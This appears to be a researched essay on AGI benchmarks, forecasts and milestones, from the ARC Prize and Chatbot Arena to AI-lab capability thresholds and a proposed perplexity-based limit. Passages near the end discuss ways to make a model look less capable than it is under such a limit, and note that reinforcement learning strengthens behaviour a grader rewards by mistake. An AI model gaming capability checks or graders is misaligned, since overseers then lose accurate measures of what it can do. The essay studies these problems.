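*ARC Prize 2025* names the refinement loop as the year's main theme. In this method, a program proposes a rule for a puzzle, tries it on the solved examples, and uses the errors to improve it. One entrant's program wrote its rules in English and another's wrote them in Python. The test suits this method because every puzzle comes with solved examples that the program can check its rules against. Much real work has no such examples, which makes a refinement loop harder to build.

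In 2026 the prominent method was the coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. In Frieder's entry for ARC-AGI-2, several agents separately wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step checked and revised their answers. In ARC-AGI-3's games, the agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. Frieder's agents did not change the model's parameters during a game, although Chollet and colleagues had expected test-time training to spread to commercial products from 2026.

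| Contest | Test | Winning score | Prominent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | Brute-force search |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | Test-time training, refinement loops |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Coding agents |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Coding agents |

Yi-Chia Chen achieved the 91.25% score and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% and that 8,466 teams took part across the two contests, up from 1,455 the year before.

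### Better methods or better models

Winning scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose by 67 points in a year, and much of that rise probably came from better general-purpose models rather than from anything invented for the contest.

Case and Danger's experiment suggests how much new methods could improve the results of an old model. They added a solver that uses no neural network to the system built by NVARC, the 2025 winner. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, about seven points above the original winning score. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69%. Frieder scored 87.22% with an openly available language model of 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's.

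Fitting a model that large onto the contest hardware took a lot of engineering. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would fill about 350 gigabytes, but the four graphics cards had only 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some parts of the model, stored others at three bits per parameter, and retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. He attributes the score to many such choices together, not to any single one.

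Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. When it won an earlier prize in June, the team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the game as an image. It said hand-built tools had made the results worse.

These comparisons are not controlled, because the entries differ in many ways at once. A controlled test would run a 2026 coding agent on a 2025 model, with the same hardware and puzzles. Even that might not settle the question, because newer models may owe part of their advantage to having trained on more ARC-like puzzles.

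Commercial systems were also ahead of the contest entrants. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle, while NVARC scored 24% for $0.20. By March 2026, eight months before the contest ended, commercial models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2. The entrants were therefore partly catching up, on a much tighter budget, with progress that companies had already made.

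It is harder to tell how much the puzzles changed what the companies built. Chollet and colleagues say that seven well-funded startups told them in 2024 that they had shifted their priorities to ARC-AGI, and that several large companies had started internal projects. In 2025 the four leading American developers all published ARC-AGI scores for new models. But reasoning models, which raised those scores the most, were also better at mathematics and programming, so companies had plenty of reason to build them anyway. There is good evidence that ARC Prize redirected the research of people who entered its contests, but only weak evidence that it redirected anyone else's.

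### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began with the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government uses them to manage the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later extended it to any measure that becomes a target.

A benchmark can fail in this way even if nobody trains on it. Developers build many versions of a model, test them all and keep the one that scores best. Its high score is usually due partly to luck. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting, because information about the test leaks into the developers' decisions. The ImageNet organizers tried to prevent this by limiting each team to two checks a week against the hidden answers. In 2015 they banned a team from the Chinese company Baidu for a year because it had used about 30 accounts to make at least 200 checks in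 six months.

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, made this kind of selection easier. A visitor types a request, sees anonymous replies from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions leading up to the release of Llama 4.

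Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each measured rating has a typical error of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of the votes between them, but on a crowded leaderboard that lead can move it up several places. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

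Real versions also differ in quality. If their true ratings also vary by a typical 10 points, the best of 27 will score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead will be real. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. It is unclear how much testing more versions helps in general. They say in one place that testing 10 versions added about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 added about 50.

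Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models competed on the same leaderboard. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that every company could submit as many versions as it liked, capacity permitting, and that larger companies submit more because they develop more. It also correctly points out that the difference between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a company that publishes only its best result benefits from such random error.

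The site's operators have a better argument when the versions really differ. They think private testing is good if it helps companies build models that millions of people prefer, The Decoder reports. Whether they are right depends on how well a quick vote reflects the quality of an answer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive a reply is to typical users, rather than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. A voter who asks a medical question, for example, will often prefer a confident, friendly reply and has no easy way to check whether it is correct.

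In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the site now called Arena with a version tuned for conversation, which differed from the version Meta released. The released version later came 32nd. Under a policy dated April 2026, Arena requires companies to confirm in writing that the model it tests is the one they will release, and it removes models that are not public within two weeks of their score (Arena, 2026). These rules make it harder to test one model and release another, but a company that tests many versions and then releases the winner would still comply.

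Goodhart's law has a stronger effect when developers train on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on the same amount of data but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When they raised that share from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gains on other tests were small. A company could therefore climb the leaderboard without improving its model much at anything else.

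Entrants to the ARC Prize contests did something similar. One group published 400,000 extra puzzles in the ARC style, and another wrote software that produces endless variations of the 400 public training puzzles. The 2025 winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles. The rules allowed this, and it helped with the hidden puzzles, but it fits poorly with the aim of posing problems that people and machines could not have prepared for.

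### When gains carry over

A developer who wants five more points on a test can improve the model in general or train it on similar tasks. If the training takes a week and general improvement takes three months, most teams under pressure will choose the training. Hidden and varied test items make this training less effective, and a contest that pays for new ideas gives people a reason to work on general improvement instead. The best way to check whether a model has improved in general is to see if its scores also rise on tests that nobody was targeting.

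Progress on ImageNet held up surprisingly well on new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and gains on the old set corresponded to even larger gains on the new. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to slightly harder photographs. Although thousands of people had spent years tuning their methods to the old test set, the researchers found no sign that the progress was an illusion.

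In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le tested whether progress on ImageNet also helped with other images. They compared 16 networks on 12 other image collections. After some extra training, networks that were better at ImageNet were usually better on the other collections too, with a correlation of 0.96. But on two small collections whose categories were very similar to one another, training on ImageNet beforehand barely helped.

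The ARC contests have a less certain record. CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model solve only the kind of puzzle they were built for, so any general benefit has to come from other people using their ideas. The company Poetiq used a refinement loop to raise Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at 38 times the cost. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, a critic objected that the method might not help with real applications. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver is specialized but the system behind it is for general use. Results on unrelated tasks would help settle the disagreement.

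A saturated test can also become useful again when researchers add a restriction. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, uses the old puzzles to study how much a system can learn from few examples, and ignores language models and entries that rely on large amounts of artificial data. His small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Its 44% score is far below what commercial models get, but it provides evidence about learning from little data that their scores do not.

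### The trouble with halfway points

Most benchmarks rest on the assumption that a system on its way to AGI will show partial success. Ben Goertzel, an early advocate of AGI research, doubted this in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). He argued that human-like intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", in which several kinds of memory and learning help each other when one gets stuck. A system with most of these parts may still perform badly if they don't yet work together. And on almost any test of partial progress, a narrow program built for that test may beat it.

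For example, suppose a job needs ten abilities, and a system gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the job only 11% of the time. At 90% per ability, it will succeed 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Someone who tested only the finished job would see poor results for years and then rapid success. In the meantime, a specialized program that does this job half the time would look much more advanced.

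The history of language models since then partly contradicts Goertzel. Models with obvious gaps have been useful, and combined measures such as Epoch AI's index have tracked their improvement for years. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit his view better, since the best score under the standard rules rose from almost zero to more than half within six months. Models that did well on separate skills also scored low on whole freelance projects, which fits his view too. But his argument can protect any project from criticism. Funders need some way to tell a nearly finished AGI from a hopeless project, and a low score can't do that if both might score badly.

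In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Sam Adams, Itamar Arel, Joscha Bach and colleagues, including Goertzel, had proposed getting around the problem with seven scenarios that each require many abilities at once, rather than one test or a ladder of separate skills. A system might have to learn what children learn in preschool, or go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, an idea from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The researchers expected different teams to start in different places and approach general intelligence by different routes.

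One of the roadmap's scenarios was to learn a wide range of video games, including ones the developers had not seen. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this, though its games are much simpler than commercial ones. The roadmap had no common data, leaderboard or prize money, and it influenced research far less than ImageNet did. Broad scenarios are harder to exploit than narrow tasks, but they are harder to score, so researchers have less to compete over.

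### Low bars and sufficient tests

ARC Prize treats passing its tests as necessary for AGI but not sufficient. In its view, a system that can't solve simple puzzles and games that ordinary people can solve is not AGI, but a system that can solve them may still lack many other abilities. Others have looked for a test that would be sufficient. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which would require machines to do the jobs that people are paid to do and would measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably.

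A low bar and a sufficient test differ in degree. Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is AGI, and that any AGI would pass a certain test. If only 5% of systems that fall short of AGI would also pass, a pass raises the chance to 69%. If half of them would pass, a pass raises it only to 18%. In both cases a failure rules AGI out, provided the test was fair to the system.

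A system that passes a test nobody has prepared for probably has broad abilities, but once the test becomes a famous target, developers find narrower ways to pass it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and it happened with chess in the decades before Deep Blue's victory. Nilsson's test is more resistant to this, because even a developer who used a separate trick for every job would have automated the economy.

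A test with a low bar is cheap to build and quick to give, and it directs research toward one specific weakness. It also yields a clear prediction that can turn out to be wrong. But passing it proves very little, so the designers have to publish another test, and critics then accuse them of moving the goalposts. Designers can reduce this problem by saying in advance what a pass will not prove, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3.

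A sufficient test would give people an answer they could act on, but it would have to cover so much that it might take years to run. It would also be a poor guide for daily research, because a developer can't wait for results from every occupation before choosing between two training methods. And people would still argue about whether the test was broad enough.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the term "AGI" suggests an agreement about goals that doesn't exist, and that researchers should pursue more specific and varied goals. *ARC Prize 2025*, by contrast, describes its test as a "north star toward AGI". If researchers pursue several goals, a flaw in one test misdirects only some of them, and a method that does badly on the most popular test can still find support. This happened on a small scale with the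 Tiny Recursive Model, which won a prize for papers but would not have won one for its score.

When there are many targets, nobody has to accept a result they dislike, because a company and its critics can each cite whichever score suits them. Setting several low passing scores would limit this if the organizers announced them before the results came in and kept some of the tests hidden, because a system that missed any one of them would still have a known gap.

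## Test scores as milestones in forecasts, contracts and safety rules

ARC Prize left little room for dispute in its rules for the grand prize that Yi-Chia Chen won. It fixed the puzzles, the hardware and the scoring in advance, set a passing score of 85%, named itself the tester and promised money for a pass. Anyone who wants to act on a test score likewise needs a fixed definition of what the test measures, a threshold, a tester whom everyone involved accepts, and a consequence.

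Suppose an investor promises a company $10 million if its model scores 85% on ARC-AGI-3, but the contract doesn't name a harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so both sides could claim to be right. The more that depends on a score, the more reason people have to dispute or manipulate it, as Goodhart's law predicts.

### Google DeepMind's grid of levels

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a grid for classifying AI systems. Its rows are levels of performance, mostly measured against adults who have the relevant skill. Its columns separate narrow systems, which do one task or a small group of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills.

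| Level | Performance | Narrow examples (2023) | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
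| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

Level 0 is for software without AI, such as calculators. Narrow and general systems have separate columns, so a strong narrow system can't pass as a general one. Deep Blue was rated "Virtuoso" for chess, but only in the narrow column. ChatGPT was in the general column, at the lowest level of AI. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what many people had previously meant by AGI.

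The scheme sets clear thresholds but doesn't list the tasks they apply to. Suppose a system beats 95% of skilled adults on 60 tasks out of 100, but only 20% on the other 40. It is Expert if a system must meet a level's threshold on most tasks, and Emerging if it must do so on all of them. A different list of 100 tasks could also change the 60/40 split. The ten-faculty framework of Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, would supply some of the missing tests.

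Neither scheme measures what Burnell and colleagues call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, two systems at the same level may differ in how readily they take risks, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to release them.

The levels also have no official tester, and moving up a level has no set consequences. They work well enough as a shared vocabulary, but a government would have to decide who measures "Competent AGI" and how before writing it into a law.

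### Four conditions for weakly general AI

Forecasters have to be more exact, because someone eventually decides who was right. Metaculus, a website that scores people's predictions, has a long-running question about when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. One system has to meet all four of these conditions:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, but nobody ever won the silver prize, and the contest last ran in 2019. |
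| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande | Met by models tuned for the task. |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met. GPT-4 got 700 out of 800 in 2023. The limit on training data is very hard to check. |
| Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play | Not clearly met. Specialized programs have explored every room, but with far more practice. |

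The results in the table also come from several systems, while the question requires a single system that isn't just a bundle of separate programs. GPT-6 Astra's success on unfamiliar games makes it likely that a current model could learn Montezuma's Revenge in time, but someone has to run the test and publish the result.

When Metaculus users wrote these conditions, all four seemed to require abilities that machines lacked. The remaining obstacles have less to do with ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics may still fail because its training data contained too many old exams, and one condition depends on a contest that is no longer held. Forecasters therefore have to predict how the judges will interpret the rules as well as what AI will be able to do. The rules also accept a credible statement from the developers in place of a public demonstration, so the company that built the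 system may also be the one that tests it.

The exact definition can affect a forecast more than anything people learn about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, describes a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The second target also depends on businesses adopting the machines, but it is hard to explain a 69-year gap by adoption alone. Rewording a question about the same target can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

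Sarma and colleagues recommend tying plans to observable triggers instead of a predicted date. In one of their examples, once AI systems complete software projects that take several weeks, governments would revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away. This threshold is rough, and someone would still have to choose the projects and the success rate.

### Turning measured progress into a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines its milestones by what a company would choose to do. The leading company has an Automated Coder when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Nobody can observe these milestones directly, because no company faces such a choice, so the forecasters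 need a measurable proxy.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters at first used METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August the forecasters had become unhappy with the measure. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A model might complete month-long test tasks and still be unable to replace an engineer.

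Their preferred alternative was uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. They extrapolated the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, the uplift will be 2 in six months and 3 in a year.

In November the group made a much larger change, after METR measured progress at Anthropic. METR's main published measure was an internal version of the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

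Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

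| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

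Several of the methods rely on figures from the same company, so they do not independently confirm one another. The METR estimate, the biggest single reason for the change, is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. If METR's 80% guess applied to a 1.4-fold acceleration, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold.

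That difference is larger than it looks because researchers are only one input to AI progress, alongside computing power, so they must become much more productive to double the overall rate. Cotra estimates that doubling it requires speeding up their work four- to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold by now because new ideas get harder to find. A 1.3-fold speed-up would require far less automation, so it would be weaker evidence that fully automated research is close.

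METR also relied on other evidence, but few people can check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but without that evidence readers have to decide how far to trust its judgment.

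### What the public record can support

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but instead audited the data available on 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. Predicting METR's time horizon from training compute requires systems for which both figures are public, and only seven of the 62 qualified. Companies had not disclosed enough to estimate training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and METR had not published a horizon for any of the 35 open-weight ones.

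The audit also relied mostly on one source, METR's time-horizon work, which supplied 52 of its 71 measurements. If METR's tasks favor a certain kind of model, all 52 results share that bias, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Replacing an old test with a new one can also move a forecast, even if the model being tested has not changed. Suppose a milestone is six doublings of the time horizon away, and the horizon doubles every four months on METR's original tasks. The forecast date is then 24 months away. Costa found about 1.2 doublings on METR's enlarged set for each doubling on the original tasks. At that rate, the same six doublings would take about 20 months, or anywhere from 17 to 23.5 months given the uncertainty in the 1.2.

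Seven systems tested on both versions are too few to measure such a conversion well. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both. The audit covers a selected sample and doesn't show that forecasting is impossible. A forecaster can state which version of the test a prediction refers to and arrange in advance to test enough systems on both versions when the test changes.

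### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

For several years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, based on economically valuable work, is too vague to settle a dispute between two companies.

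According to news reports from December 2024 that Willison quotes, the companies had privately agreed on a more exact definition, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A profit figure is easier to apply than the Charter's definition, but profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. OpenAI might meet the target with a narrow system that was very good at selling advertising, and would miss it with a general system that it gave away.

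Until late 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which might have ended or changed Microsoft's rights. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would continue through 2032, whatever the panel decided. The announcement did not name the experts or the tests they would use, and the agreement had no public definition of AGI or threshold for verifying it.

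The panel no longer seems to have anything to decide. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the announcement supports this, since none of the payments or licenses it describes depend on AGI. The new dates and payment cap are easier to verify than the AGI milestone they replaced.

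### Greg Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived

On September 3, little more than four months after the new terms, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. He told reporters, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he presented this as his personal belief.

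Reports of the launch differ on how OpenAI defines AGI. The Next Web gives the definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Fortune (2026) says OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, while the Charter requires only most of it. A system could easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

EconoTimes objects that OpenAI's published results, which include no GDPval score, don't show that Astra meets the Charter's definition. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a clear improvement, but one computer-use test is weak evidence about most economically valuable work, and Astra left more than a quarter of the test undone. Axios adds that it was unclear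 whether Astra could do advanced work in practice without serious errors.

It is also reasonable to suspect the company's motives, since OpenAI was about to sell the model and Gizmodo calls hype common when AI companies release new ones. But a commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, and critics would need their own definition to show that it is.

Brockman's account of how AGI arrived gives him a better defense. Fortune reports that he once expected a single big moment, but now thinks AGI came in bits and pieces and that Astra is a reasonable choice for the first such model. If generality increases gradually, any starting date is partly a matter of convention, like the age at which a child becomes an adult. Google DeepMind's levels reflect a similar view. Societies still set an age of adulthood when legal rights depend on it, but by September Microsoft's payments no longer depended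 on AGI, so nobody had to rule on Brockman's claim.

### Safety rules and capability thresholds

Several AI companies have published policies that describe dangerous levels of capability and require extra safeguards before the company continues with a model that reaches one. To check for a capability, testers give the model tasks that should be easier than causing the real harm. If the model fails even with good tools and plenty of attempts, the company can rule out the capability and continue. If the model succeeds, the company must run harder tests or treat the capability as present.

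OpenAI has a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which The Next Web describes as the ability to find previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. In August OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing because the model might reach this level. It then classified Astra as its first critical model for cybersecurity, limited the initial release to selected organizations and blocked the most advanced hacking abilities in both versions. OpenAI also reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A perfect score sets no upper limit on ability, so the test can no longer show that a model is below a threshold.

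OpenAI applied the threshold to itself. Brockman said the US government had reviewed Astra before the release and asked for no changes. But as The Next Web explains, an executive order from June made this review voluntary and gave agencies no power to withhold approval. The European Commission can evaluate models only after they are on the market.

Tests can no longer rule out that Anthropic's threshold for the speed of research has been met. According to Cotra, a policy in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for this threshold. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other resources.

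In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its best estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

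METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models as of July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

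No benchmark is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2, especially when reasonable analyses of the same data range from 1.1 to 2.9. The outcome depends on how the policy treats uncertainty. Anthropic was just below the threshold in August if safeguards apply only when the best estimate exceeds 2, but over it if they apply as soon as 2 is plausible. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because waiting for certainty may mean the warning comes too late. It will also cause more false alarms, which take up the company's time.

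METR compared the past year with the year before, when AI was already helping with some of the work. If that help had already sped up progress, the comparison understates how much progress has accelerated since before AI contributed much.

### A limit based on perplexity

In November, OpenAI proposed an industry-wide limit on AI models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their proposal would require companies to have adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

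Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. This is equivalent to choosing among about 2.8 equally likely options for each token. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

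Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. It is 1.04 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked the loss since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on private company code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, a perplexity of about 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of about 2.1.

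The measure has advantages for setting a limit. It needs no answer key or human graders, and developers can calculate it before a model learns to act on its own. It also changes gradually, whereas an exam may go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within months. But the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to models that solve open problems is only 0.23 on the loss scale, so a limit would have to be very precise.

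Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. His best evidence is that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. On Epoch AI's similar scale, a gap that large represents about a year of recent progress. The difference arose after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text and the only one the proposed limit would measure.

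A company that reached the limit on pretraining could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning also strengthens any behavior the grader rewards by mistake, and a limit on pretraining alone would give companies a reason to use more reinforcement learning.

Different companies' figures are also hard to compare, because each company tests its models on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so the same model would score better at a company that has more of it. The way a model divides text into tokens also affects the result. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 225. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.75. That difference is about two thirds of the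 gap between GPT-3.5 and the models that solve open problems. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

Kaplan's other objection is that perplexity is easy to game. The usual defense, hiding the test, is designed for companies that want high scores, but a company near a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. It could leave a certain kind of code out of pretraining, measure the loss on that code, and then teach the model to write it. Hiding the test does little to prevent this if the company knows roughly what kind of text it contains.

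Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would not pass the first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. But according to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside body to check the results, whereas Kaplan discusses placing evaluators inside the companies. Those evaluators could test every company's models on the same hidden text, which would make the figures comparable. To measure gains from reinforcement learning, they would also have to test the finished models, which would require the benchmarks and combined indexes that perplexity was supposed to replace.
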